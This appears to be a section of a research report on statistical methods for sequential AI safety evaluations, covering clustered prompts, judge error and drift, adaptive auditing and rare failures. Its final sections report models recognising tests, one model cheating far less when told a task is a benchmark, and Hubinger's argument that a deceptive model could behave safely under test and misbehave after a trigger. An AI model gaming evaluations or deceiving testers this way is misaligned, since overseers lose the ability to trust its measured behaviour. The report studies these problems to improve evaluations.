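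Shuffling doesn't make related results independent. If a test set contains 30 requests in ten wordings each, shuffling spreads out the related wordings, but there are still only 30 different requests. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests models on share-price charts, treats replays of individual pairs of charts in its released code as useful for budgeting, but bases its claim to validity on one score per episode, meaning one asset on one date. Random selection helps when the pool is far larger than the run. A team that draws 200 prompts at random from 10,000 equally common templates can expect only about two pairs to share a template.

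### Modelling the dependence

The second row of the table comes from a model of the clusters. Under the beta distribution used above, the probability that all ten responses to a prompt are safe is 94.3% if the overall failure rate is 2% and 86.2% if it is 5%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.094, far below the 1.36 it would be if the responses were independent.

*Distributed Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Dependent Sensor Observations* (2019) shows that modelling dependence correctly can reduce both missed signals and the number of observations needed. It simulates an SPRT that tests for a signal in readings from several sensors and is designed to keep each error rate at or below 1%. In one case, the readings were dependent only when the signal was present. An SPRT that treated them as independent missed the signal in 12.5% of runs and took about 12.5 observations on average. A version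 that modelled the dependence missed it in 0.4% of runs and took an average of 2.6 observations.

The test does not give this protection if the team's statistical model is wrong. If the true correlation is 1 and the team assumes 0.5, an AI model with a 5% failure rate gets through the required 34 prompts without a failure 17% of the time. A high correlation is difficult to estimate. Zhang and Martinez fitted a beta-binomial model, which allows for clusters in this way, to their repeated judgements. On the main set of items, its 95% intervals for the rate of wrong acceptances contained the true value in about 90% of settings, while the intervals from a model that assumed independence never did. But in simulations with ten judgements per item and correlations of 0.75 and 0.9, the beta-binomial intervals for the total error rate contained the true value only 56% and 36% of the time, respectively.

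As a partial check, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests computing the uncertainty both from a model with one shared effect per cluster and from clustered standard errors, which don't assume any particular pattern of dependence within clusters. If the two estimates disagree, results are probably more strongly related in some clusters than in others.

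### A null about the next result

An e-process can handle dependent results as long as each new multiplier has an average of at most 1 given everything that came before. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses this condition to monitor a deployed model for shifts. The team can therefore test the null hypothesis that, at every step, the chance that the next response is a failure, given the results so far, is at least 5%. The guarantee then holds even if the failure rate varies between 5% and 30% during the run.

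But this null leaves out some unsafe models. In the clustered example, after nine safe responses to a prompt, the tenth has only a 0.5% chance of being a failure, although the model fails on 5% of responses overall. Such a model lies outside the null, so the test does not limit the chance of passing it. A sorted list that begins with easy prompts causes the same problem. The team can cover the clustered case by stating the null in terms of the average failure rate over the next whole cluster, and the sorted case by shuffling the prompts.

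### What Lai's theorem assumes

Lai's 1981 theorem extends the SPRT's efficiency to dependent data, but it does not justify running the ordinary test on clustered results. According to Tartakovsky and colleagues, the likelihood ratio must be built from the conditional probability of each result given all the earlier ones. In the beta example, the first safe response to a prompt multiplies the ratio by 1.032, the second by 1.015 and the tenth by only 1.003, because by then another safe response is nearly certain.

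The log of this ratio, divided by the number of observations, must also converge to a positive limit I under the alternative and a negative limit under the null. It must converge fast enough that the last time it strays noticeably from its limit has a finite average. Otherwise, the average length of the test could be infinite. When these conditions hold, the SPRT's average length under the alternative approaches ln(1/α)/I as the error limits shrink, and no other test with the same error limits has a shorter average length to first order. Lai proved a matching result for the 2-SPRT.

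These efficiency results assume that the conditional probabilities are correct. The change-of-measure argument that limits α also holds under dependence, but only if the ratio uses the true joint probabilities. The SPRT that treats clustered responses as independent doesn't use them, and it passes the 5% model in 42% of runs, even though its log-ratio per response settles at the same value as with independent data. Tartakovsky extends Lai's theory to several composite hypotheses, including with the adaptive test described earlier, which removes the need to know the alternative's parameters. The tester still has to specify how each result depends on the past.

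### Monitors that kept firing on forecast streams

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested an anytime-valid monitor on real data that break its assumptions. They took three models that forecast time series such as electricity use, traffic and weather, and added a component that corrected the forecasts as new data arrived. To detect changes in the errors, the monitor tested whether the error scores were exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally probable. It fired when the evidence against exchangeability reached 20.

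A textbook version of the monitor raised an alarm in all 135 runs, although nobody had tampered with the data. If the scores had been exchangeable, it would have raised one in at most about 7 of those runs on average. The same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial i.i.d. scores. Two detectors designed for repeated monitoring also raised alarms in all 135 runs.

Each alarm triggered a correction, and the corrections did harm. On the weather data, they made the forecasts so inaccurate that the run had to be cut short in all six cases for two of the three forecasting models.

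*The Premise Is the Problem*, a follow-up by Han, Li and colleagues (2026), identified one cause. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, and a new one started at every step, so consecutive scores shared 95 of their 96 target values. In a simulation where the forecasts were correct and nothing changed, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only forecasts that started 96 steps apart restored the guarantee. On the real data, keeping every 96th score cut the share of sequences with an alarm from about 65% to 4%, though having so few scores also gives a sequence less chance to raise an alarm.

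Ville's inequality did not fail in these studies. The monitor correctly detected that the scores weren't exchangeable, and the mistake was to read that as a sign of harmful change. Han and Qu don't claim that the real data were stable, so some of the alarms may have reflected real shifts. Safety evaluators could create the same overlap by grading excerpts from one long agent run that share most of their text. Han and Qu recommend running the monitor, exactly as deployed, on data where the assumptions hold and reporting how often it fires on clean real data. An evaluation team can test its stopping rule the same way, using simulated results from a model at the limit that are clustered like the team's own prompts.

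### Catching a change during the run

Suppose a candidate never fails, but after 90 prompts its developer replaces it with a version that fails 10% of the time. The SPRT needs only seven more safe responses to accept the candidate, so there is a 48% chance that the team will deploy the new version after testing it on only seven prompts.

Using the same exact versions of the candidate, the judge and the test software throughout the run prevents most such errors. Where a provider doesn't offer fixed versions, the team can mix in anchors, a fixed set of items that it repeats during the run and leaves out of the main count. It resubmits old responses for grading to detect changes in the judge, and resends old prompts to detect changes in the candidate.

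Anchor results vary even when nothing has changed. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled a Llama model 20 times per harmful prompt and found that a single sample agreed with the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence of a real change, and the team needs a rule for accumulating evidence across answers.

The classical rule for detecting a change is the CUSUM test. It adds up log-likelihood ratios for "changed" against "unchanged" and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, so that a long period before the change doesn't keep the test from detecting it promptly. Suppose the candidate normally fails on half of its anchor prompts, and the team wants to notice a rise to 70%. Each failure adds 0.336 and each safe response subtracts 0.511. If the test raises an alarm when the total reaches 6.9 (ln 1,000), the average wait for a false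 alarm is at least 1,000 anchors. After a change to 70%, detection takes about 84 anchors. If the team sends one anchor for every four test prompts, about 340 test prompts go by before detection, which is more than many SPRT runs use.

Because of the resets, a CUSUM test will always raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Its guarantee is about the average time until the first false alarm. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) points out that this average doesn't describe a monitor that restarts after each alarm, and proposes limiting the expected number of false alarms per observation instead.

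*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used an e-process to detect changes in a judge through anchors, which are items that people had already scored. The current judge rescored one anchor at every fifth position, and the e-process tested whether the average gap between the judge's and people's scores, given the past, had changed since the start. One real change was from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. On a set of graded assistant responses, the method detected this change in 60 of 60 runs with 200 anchors, and in 4 of 60 with 50 anchors and rescoring at every twentieth position.

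Li ran two older methods on the same anchor scores. A z-test on the most recent scores, repeated after each new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs without a change. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, kept false alarms to 8% after calibration on separate runs, but it detected the change of judge only 8% of the time. The e-process gave false alarms in 3% of runs.

Too few anchors can lead to the wrong diagnosis. Li also used the same judge to monitor the product for falling quality. With an artificially harsher judge and the smaller anchor budget, this monitor usually raised its alarm first, and the procedure wrongly diagnosed a decline in the product in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors at every fifth position, it never made this error on this data set.

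Slow detection is the main limitation for a safety evaluation. The e-process took a median of 498 items to detect the lenient judge, but a model that never fails passes the SPRT after 97 prompts. Anchors spread through such a short run will catch only large changes. The team should therefore store every response and, before acting on a pass, have one fixed version of the judge regrade them all. Regrading doesn't help if the candidate changed, because the earlier results then describe a model that is no longer available. In that case, the test has to start again with a likelihood ratio of 1.

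## Choosing prompts adaptively and using up a benchmark

Most of the tests so far assume that the team draws each prompt at random from a large population. Evaluators often don't do this. They may choose the next prompt based on earlier results, to save samples or to find failures. They also tend to work from a benchmark, a fixed list of test items that eventually runs out.

### Weighting results by the chance of selection

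Suppose 10% of the jailbreak prompts in the population use role-play, and a candidate fails on 32% of these and 2% of the others. Its failure rate is 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%, exactly at the limit. If an evaluator notices that role-play works and starts drawing half of the prompts from that group, the observed failure rate rises to 17%. Omitting role-play prompts is more dangerous. An evaluator who does so because the weakness is already known will observe a failure rate of 2%, and the SPRT of 5% against 2% will pass the candidate 92.5% of the time.

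The evaluator can correct this with the weights used earlier for human preferences: the probability in the population divided by the probability of selection. With half of the prompts from each group, a role-play failure counts as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and any other failure as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The average weighted result is then

0.5 × 0.32 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 1.8 = 5%.

The evaluator may change the selection probabilities after every response, and the next weighted result still averages 5% whatever has happened so far. A sequential test can therefore multiply its evidence by 1 + λ(0.05 − wx), where w is the weight, x is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is a bet fixed before the prompt is selected. The average multiplier is at most 1 for any model at or above the limit, so the e-process guarantee holds. The guarantee fails if the choice depends on anything but the past, for example if the evaluator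 discards a response after seeing its grade. Every prompt must also have some chance of selection, as the first row of the table shows.

| Share of prompts using role-play | Unweighted failure rate | Weighted failure rate | Prompts needed for equal precision, relative to random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 1.8% | – |
| 10% (random sampling) | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| 30% | 11% | 5% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 17% | 5% | 0.76 |
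| 80% | 26% | 5% | 1.74 |

Drawing 30% of the prompts from the weak group reduces the number of prompts needed by a third. But drawing 80% from it wastes samples, because each rare failure outside the group then has a weight of 4.5.

Large weights also slow a sequential test. The multiplier can't be negative, so λ can be at most 1/(w − 0.05), where w is the largest possible weight. If weights can reach 2.5, a model that never fails needs at least 149 safe responses to pass, compared with 59 under random sampling.

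### What adaptive selection saves

An evaluator learns most from prompts whose results are hard to predict. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses the records of older models to identify such questions. The method predicts the new model's chance of answering each question correctly, favours questions with uncertain outcomes, and corrects the average prediction with weighted results. Uniform sampling needed up to five times as many questions to produce an equally narrow confidence interval. The method's interval is valid only if the evaluator fixes the number of questions beforehand.

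Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a preliminary paper from July, use the same predictions but let the evaluator stop at any time. They compute a confidence sequence for the benchmark score, and build the e-process against each possible score in two ways:

- The betting construction estimates the benchmark score from the average prediction plus a weighted correction for the latest result, then bets on whether this estimate is above or below the score under test.
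- The projection construction uses reverse information projection, with the predictions as the alternative. The null contains every set of question-level probabilities that would produce the score under test.

They combined each construction with four rules for choosing questions. The growth rule chooses questions to maximize the growth of evidence against whichever end of the current confidence sequence has the slower growth. Uniform sampling gives every question the same chance. The other two rules combine these with questions that would improve the predictions, one on a fixed schedule and the other in response to the results.

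In simulations with 500 questions, uniform sampling sometimes beat the adaptive rules. The betting construction took much longer with the growth rule than with uniform sampling, even when the simulated evaluator knew the true question-level probabilities. The growth rule gives some questions a very small chance of selection, which forces the bets to be small. With predicted probabilities, no rule was best for all five types of simulated model, but betting with uniform sampling was competitive for all of them. Poor predictions harmed the projection construction more than the betting construction, because the projection construction uses them as its alternative hypothesis.

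These results come from only 50 runs per setting with the true probabilities and 16 with predicted ones. Hsu and Shekhar also warn that their implementation, which checks a finite grid of scores, does not in general guarantee the error limit. Their target widths of 5 to 15 percentage points are too large to distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 5% one.

*Cer-Eval* (2025) divides the test items into groups, samples from them adaptively, and reports needing 20% to 40% fewer test items. Its guarantee assumes fixed groups, but its practical algorithm keeps redrawing them based on the same results that it uses to compute the confidence interval. *CELEUS* (2026), which Zhou, Ye and colleagues presented at an ICML workshop, addresses this gap. In a simulation built to test the problem, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true value at the moment of stopping in 16.1% of runs, compared with 2.1% for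 CELEUS.

CELEUS uses a smaller language model to help predict the score on each unevaluated item, and corrects the predictions with weighted results. Every remaining item keeps at least 40% of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, so no weight exceeds 2.5. On three benchmarks, the method reached an interval five points wide with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated items than a standard e-process. However, a version with uniform sampling and no predictions needed 37% to 46% fewer, so most of the saving did not depend on adaptive selection. In the same experiments, the unweighted estimate was off by one to two percentage points throughout.

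The test closest to a safety evaluation scored the toxicity of generated text, which averaged 4.7%. CELEUS needed a median of 529 evaluations, and the standard e-process needed about 746. The researchers chose one of CELEUS's settings after trying five options on the same data, and they acknowledge that this may favour CELEUS. *Scaling up Active Testing to Large Language Models* also reports that adaptive selection gives much more accurate estimates than random selection. Adaptive selection can help, but a team that can't predict well which prompts cause failures should sample uniformly.

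### Searching for failures

An auditor who follows hunches usually can't state the selection probabilities, so the results can't be weighted to estimate the population rate. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) test other claims. They define a failure mode as a group of prompts on which the system performs below a threshold and which makes up at least a set share of the population (5% in their experiments). A system can have a failure mode even if its average performance is acceptable. For example, if role-play prompts make up 10% of the population, a model that fails on 20% of them and 1% of the rest has an overall failure rate of 2.9%.

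The audit tests a pair of null hypotheses:

- The model's null is that no failure mode exists.
- The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failure mode within a budget of m observations.

The model's null covers every large enough group, so the auditor may choose any group for any reason, without weighting the results, as long as each prompt is then drawn at random from that group. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate in any group is 5% and the alternative is 20%. Each failure multiplies the evidence by 4, and each safe response multiplies it by 0.84. Three failures in nine prompts bring the evidence to 22.8, which is enough to reject the model's null at α = 5%.

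Passing a model takes longer than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the budget is spent, no valid test can reject the auditor's null, even when it is false, more often than the test's error limit allows, because an auditor who has found nothing might still find a failure mode with the next choice. Once the budget is spent, the auditor keeps sampling to collect evidence that the chosen groups perform acceptably. With a failure-rate limit of 5% and an alternative of 2%, this is the SPRT again, and it takes at least 97 further safe responses. At most one of the two nulls can be true, so testing both requires no correction for multiple testing.

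Zhou and colleagues simulated a system's results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and lowered its accuracy in chemistry. The threshold was 85% accuracy. An auditor that knew where the weakness was could reject the model's null hypothesis after 15 to 25 observations. An adaptive auditor, which learned from the text of the questions where errors were likely, detected the weakness much more often than two auditors with plans fixed in advance, which often passed the flawed system. When the system had no weakness, every auditor usually passed it, though the adaptive ones needed considerably more observations.

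A second experiment audited a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a threshold of 83%, the system was acceptable on average but not in its weakest categories, and the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on those.

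The small samples were enough partly because the thresholds were lenient. A test can reject an error rate of 15% in favour of 5% after 27 correct answers in a row. Under a stricter safety limit, an auditor can find a group with frequent failures just as quickly, but needs many more observations to pass a system.

Passing means only that this auditor, with this budget, did not settle on a failure mode. A pass would show that the system has none only if the auditor's strategy were sure to find any that exist, and only as the budget grows without limit. If the auditor writes the prompts instead of drawing them from real use, a pass applies only to the kinds of prompt that the auditor can produce, and a failure mode the auditor finds may make up less than 5% of real prompts.

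### Why unequal searches cannot rank candidates

The number of failures found depends on both the candidate and the search. Suppose an attacker tries to obtain each of many harmful answers, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.5% against candidate A and 1% against candidate B. If the attacker makes 50 attempts per answer against A and 10 against B, it obtains 22% of the answers from A and 10% from B, so A looks more than twice as bad even though it is safer. With 50 attempts per answer against each, the attacker would obtain 22% from A and 39% from B.

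More data would not correct this, because the two percentages estimate different quantities. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken the mistake to comparing a two-year survival rate under one treatment with a three-year rate under another. They also distinguish attacks developed on the target system from attacks developed on another system and transferred to it. Equal numbers of attempts are therefore not enough for a valid comparison if the attacker tuned its prompts on A and reused them on B.

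A team can include the search for a successful attack in its definition of a failure. It draws a harmful request at random, runs the same attack procedure from scratch against each candidate with the same budget, and records whether any attempt succeeds. Each request then gives one result per candidate, and the test on discordant prompts applies. The attacker must not use what it learned from one request on the next, or the results will depend on each other.

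### The score on the list and the rate in the population

A team with a benchmark of 400 prompts may want to know how often the candidate fails on these 400, or how often it would fail in the population of prompts they represent. In the first case, the 400 results are fixed and the only randomness is the order in which the team collects them. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) develop sequential methods for this case in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*.

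Under the null hypothesis that the candidate fails on at least 5% of the list, at least 20 of the 400 items are failures. Each result changes what must remain. After n prompts and k failures, the failure rate among the unused items is at least

(20 − k) / (400 − n).

After 100 prompts with one failure, the updated failure rate is 6.3%. A test for the list uses this rate in place of the constant 5%, so a safe response now counts for more than it did at the start. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives the general formula. Election auditors, who check an announced result against paper ballots, use the same idea. *ALPHA* (2022) reports that their most widely tried method, which came from Wald's SPRT, could not handle sampling without replacement, and introduces one that can.

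| Items on the list | Failures at the 5% limit | Safe responses in a row needed to reject the null |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 45 |
| 400 | 20 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 57 |
| Unlimited | – | 59 |

The saving is small until the team has used a large part of the list. A team that uses every item knows the score exactly. *RiLACS* (2021) makes the same point about a full hand count of ballots.

Running all 400 items does not settle the second question, which is about the population rate. Suppose the candidate fails 14 of them. Its failure rate on the list is 3.5%, which is certainly below 5%. But if the items are random draws from the population, a model with a population rate of 5% would do at least this well on about 10% of such lists. A test of the population rate has to keep the null fixed at 5% throughout, and the likelihood ratio for 2% against 5% is only 0.44 at the end of the list. A team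 that has not reached a decision by then needs new prompts.

CELEUS handles the difference by adding a margin to the interval for the list. With its settings, the margin is 7.4 percentage points for 400 items and 1.5 points for 10,000. The margin depends only on the length of the list, so evaluating more of its items can't reduce it. For 400 items, the margin alone exceeds the 5% limit, so even a model with a perfect score would not pass. The margin is crude for rare failures. If the number of responses is fixed in advance at 400 and all are safe, an ordinary one-sided upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.75%.

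Both calculations require the items to be random draws from the population. Wu and colleagues note that benchmark designers often include adversarial and unusual cases, so the items may not represent what users ask. Even with a very large number of items chosen this way, the score would not estimate the rate in use.

Running the whole list again adds no new prompts either. But if the candidate's responses vary, a second run helps estimate its average failure probability on these 400 items, which is still uncertain after one complete run.

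## When the measured failure rate is not the risk that matters

A sequential test limits random error in the failure rate it measures. If the less safe model has the lower failure rate on the evaluation, more samples will make the team more certain of the wrong choice.

### How a judge can reverse the order

A judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. If a model's true failure rate is p, the share of its responses that the judge flags is

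q = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose the judge correctly flags 80% of each candidate's unsafe responses, but wrongly flags 3% of A's safe responses and only 1% of B's. This could happen if A explains at length why a request is dangerous and the judge flags the explanation because of its topic.

| Candidate | True failure rate | Failures flagged | Safe responses flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
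| A | 3% | 2.4% | 2.91% | 5.31% |
| B | 5% | 4% | 0.95% | 4.95% |

A is safer, but the judge flags it more often. With a perfect judge and independent failures, the test on discordant prompts would need about 1,140 prompts to show that A is safer. With this judge, the same kind of test would need about 45,000 prompts to reach a decision, and that decision would almost always be that B is safer. A shorter run would probably end without a decision.

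If each of the judge's two error rates were the same for both candidates, the safer model would still have the lower measured failure rate, but by a smaller margin. A test against a fixed limit could still give the wrong answer. With a judge that catches 40% of failures and never flags a safe response, a model that fails 5% of the time has a measured failure rate of 2%, and the SPRT of 5% against 2% passes it 92.5% of the time.

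### How often judges err on safety tasks

In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that respond to audio, people labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 unsafe responses, a sensitivity of 98%, but also 43 of the 314 safe ones, or 14%. A model that never failed would therefore appear to fail on about 14% of prompts. *SARSteer* concludes that its defence works, if anything, better than the judge's figures suggest, but this may not be true if the judge wrongly flags fewer responses when the defence is on.

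Other judges err in the opposite direction. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, found three judges that missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses. Without examples in the prompt, one of them did so 14 to 20 times as often. Another judge's safety filter often blocked it from grading the worst responses, so a team that drops ungraded results would underestimate the failure rate.

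A judge's errors also depend on how a model writes and what it writes about. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) showed that small changes, such as to the style of a response, could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence.

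*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that the automated judge StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them, or 22%, harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance, and their accuracy depended on which model had written the response. These figures overstate the error in an ordinary evaluation, because the sample excludes responses that StrongREJECT did not flag, including many obvious refusals. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

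An LLM judge has also reversed a real comparison between models, though of accuracy rather than safety. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's verdicts made it appear 12.7 points less accurate (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3).

### Correcting the judge with human labels

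If the team knows s and f, it can recover the true rate by solving the first equation for p:

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with s and f estimated from human-labelled responses. In the example, it restores the true rates of 3% and 5% only if the team estimates f separately for each candidate. If the team uses the average false-positive rate of 2% for both, the corrected rates are 4.2% for A and 3.8% for B, so the order is still wrong and the gap is wider than before the correction. In Fiedler's biology comparison, a shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind. Calibrating the judge separately for each model gave the right order but overstated Gemma's lead, at 14.9 points.

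When testing against a limit, Feng and colleagues convert the limit instead of the results. With candidate A's judge, a true failure rate of 5% corresponds to an observed rate of 6.85%, and a true rate of 2% corresponds to 4.54%. If the model's true rate is 2%, an SPRT between these two observed rates takes about 505 prompts on average, according to an approximate formula that gives 196 for a perfect judge.

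This calculation treats s and f as known. Suppose instead that the team estimates them from human labels on 200 of A's failures, of which the judge caught 160, and 2,000 of its safe responses, of which the judge flagged 60. The team can use 1 percentage point of its α on a lower confidence bound for each rate, which gives about 72% for s and 2.2% for f. The observed limit then falls to 5.7%, and an SPRT with the remaining 3 percentage points of α takes roughly 2,000 prompts. Finding 200 failures in a model that fails 3% of the time would also require about 6,700 human labels. If people graded every response, the SPRT would need only about 205 labels on average for a model that fails 2% of the time.

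Feng and colleagues derive when a judge is worth calibrating. If the limit is a 5% failure rate and the model fails 3% of the time, their method with this judge has less power than a direct test on the human labels alone, however many responses the judge grades. A judge with 90% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate below about 1.7% for the method to have more power than the direct test. They acknowledge that prediction-powered methods, which combine human labels with the judge's verdicts, usually have more power than theirs, and that their normal approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures.

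A cheaper plan is to have people check every response the judge flags, about five in 100 here. This removes the false positives and leaves observed failure rates of 2.4% for A and 4% for B, which ranks the two models correctly. The judge still misses failures, so people should also check a random sample of the unflagged responses.

Human graders make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that calibrating a judge against imperfect labels measures the judge's agreement with the annotators, not with the truth. The team can correct for this if it knows how often the annotators err and their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. Often neither condition will hold, for example when a harmful response sounds harmless to both the annotators and the judge.

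### Failures too rare to appear in the test

A model can pass an SPRT that compares failure rates of 5% and 2% after 97 safe responses in a row. A severe failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses has only a 9% chance of appearing in those 97. A test that needs fewer responses to settle the overall failure rate also gives the team fewer chances to see rare failures.

To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at α = 5%, the team needs 29,956 independent responses without a failure. If the judge misses a fifth of failures, the team needs about 37,400. Such a low rate still matters for a public service, because a model that answers a million requests a day would give 100 harmful responses.

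Rare failures can also change which model looks safer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, repeating each request 10,000 times per model. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. Llama looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but less safe after about 1,000.

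Judge error may explain part of this increase. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 on average has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 safe responses. Angell and colleagues used StrongREJECT as their judge, and most of the responses it flagged in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were harmless.

One method estimates small probabilities with fewer samples by drawing responses from an altered, less safe version of the model. To correct for the alteration, each harmful response is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, much as evaluators use weights to correct for adaptively chosen prompts. With 500 samples per request, the method can estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's parameters, and although the estimate is right on average, a single run can miss harms that the altered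 version rarely produces. The method is therefore good for measuring known kinds of harm, but it can't replace the 30,000 clean responses in a test against a limit.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes a lower bound on the probability that a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt. A language model writes one token, or piece of text, at a time, so its possible responses form a tree. The probability of a branch is the product of the token probabilities along it. Once the text so far is harmful, every continuation also counts as harmful. The total probability of the harmful branches found so far therefore can't exceed the true probability of a harmful response. An algorithm uses the model's internal activations to search the most promising branches first. The bound is still valid if the search is poor, though it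 is less useful.

For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, the method gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million after 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful response, so it only bounded the probability between zero and 5.2%. The lower bound proves that a harmful response is possible, but it is far too small to show that the model exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000. Upper bounds still have to come from plain sampling. Lower bounds also can't rank candidates, because the model with the smaller bound may have the higher true rate. In three of the four experiments, the judge was just a list of three terms, so a response could count as harmful for mentioning one of them.

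### Different users and tasks

Small changes in wording can greatly change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to break the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful response from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The researchers used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%, and the forecast was accurate. But both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, so this does not show that the method can forecast risks from new kinds of request.

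A different mix of tasks can reverse the models' ranking even if each model behaves exactly as it did in the test. In this example, agent tasks, in which the model acts through software tools, make up 10% of the test prompts but half of real use.

| Candidate | Failure rate in chat | Failure rate in agent tasks | Rate in the test | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
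| B | 3% | 4% | 3.1% | 3.5% |

B is safer whenever agent tasks make up more than a quarter of use. A team that records failures by task type can recalculate the rates for a new mix of tasks, but not for tasks the test left out.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models can distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance. On some benchmarks, three of the models gave an average probability above 83% that a transcript came from a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

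Developers report the same trend. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being in a test significantly more often than its predecessors. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company linked a choice the model made to awareness of a test, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures and objects that the company does not report whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of an earlier system card, gives 29% for Mythos Preview, but that figure counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Such thoughts seem much rarer in real use. According to RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time*, a secondary account of Anthropic's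 research, a Claude model believed it was in a test on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in under 1% of real sessions.

Recognising an evaluation affects the choice of model only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured changed the results, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

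peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a gap in the more dangerous direction. On a task designed to tempt models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, it cheated in 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one task, but a shift of this size could reverse a choice. A rival that cheated 20% of the time in both conditions would look worse than Fable 5.2 with the extra line, and better without it.

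### Hubinger's argument and the replies

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger set out the general problem in a 2023 essay, *When can we trust model evaluations?*. He distinguishes capability evaluations, which ask whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which ask whether it would try. He then names the assumption that each method of evaluation needs:

| Method | Assumption | What it can measure |
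|---|---|---|
| Observe the model's ordinary behaviour | The model doesn't game the test | Capability or alignment |
| First train it on the task by rewarding success | It doesn't avoid the actions that training would reward | Mainly capability |
| First train it on examples like those in the test | It can't manipulate how training changes it | Mainly capability |
| Examine how well people understand its internal workings | Not yet known | Possibly alignment |

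The sequential tests in this report use the first method. Hubinger considers it unreliable for advanced models, because a deceptive model can give safe answers during the test. It can do this without recognising every test, by behaving well by default and misbehaving only after seeing something that testers can't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. Training a model on the task makes it harder for the model to hide an ability, but the result then no longer shows what the model would do by default.

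One reply is to show that a model lacks the abilities it would need to deceive its testers. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether models can work out their situation and get around oversight, and argues that a model that fails these tests very likely could not scheme successfully once deployed. This approach accepts Hubinger's distinction but tests capability instead of alignment. The argument holds only while models fail the tests, and only if they don't fail on purpose. The rising recognition rates suggest that the first condition is becoming harder to meet.

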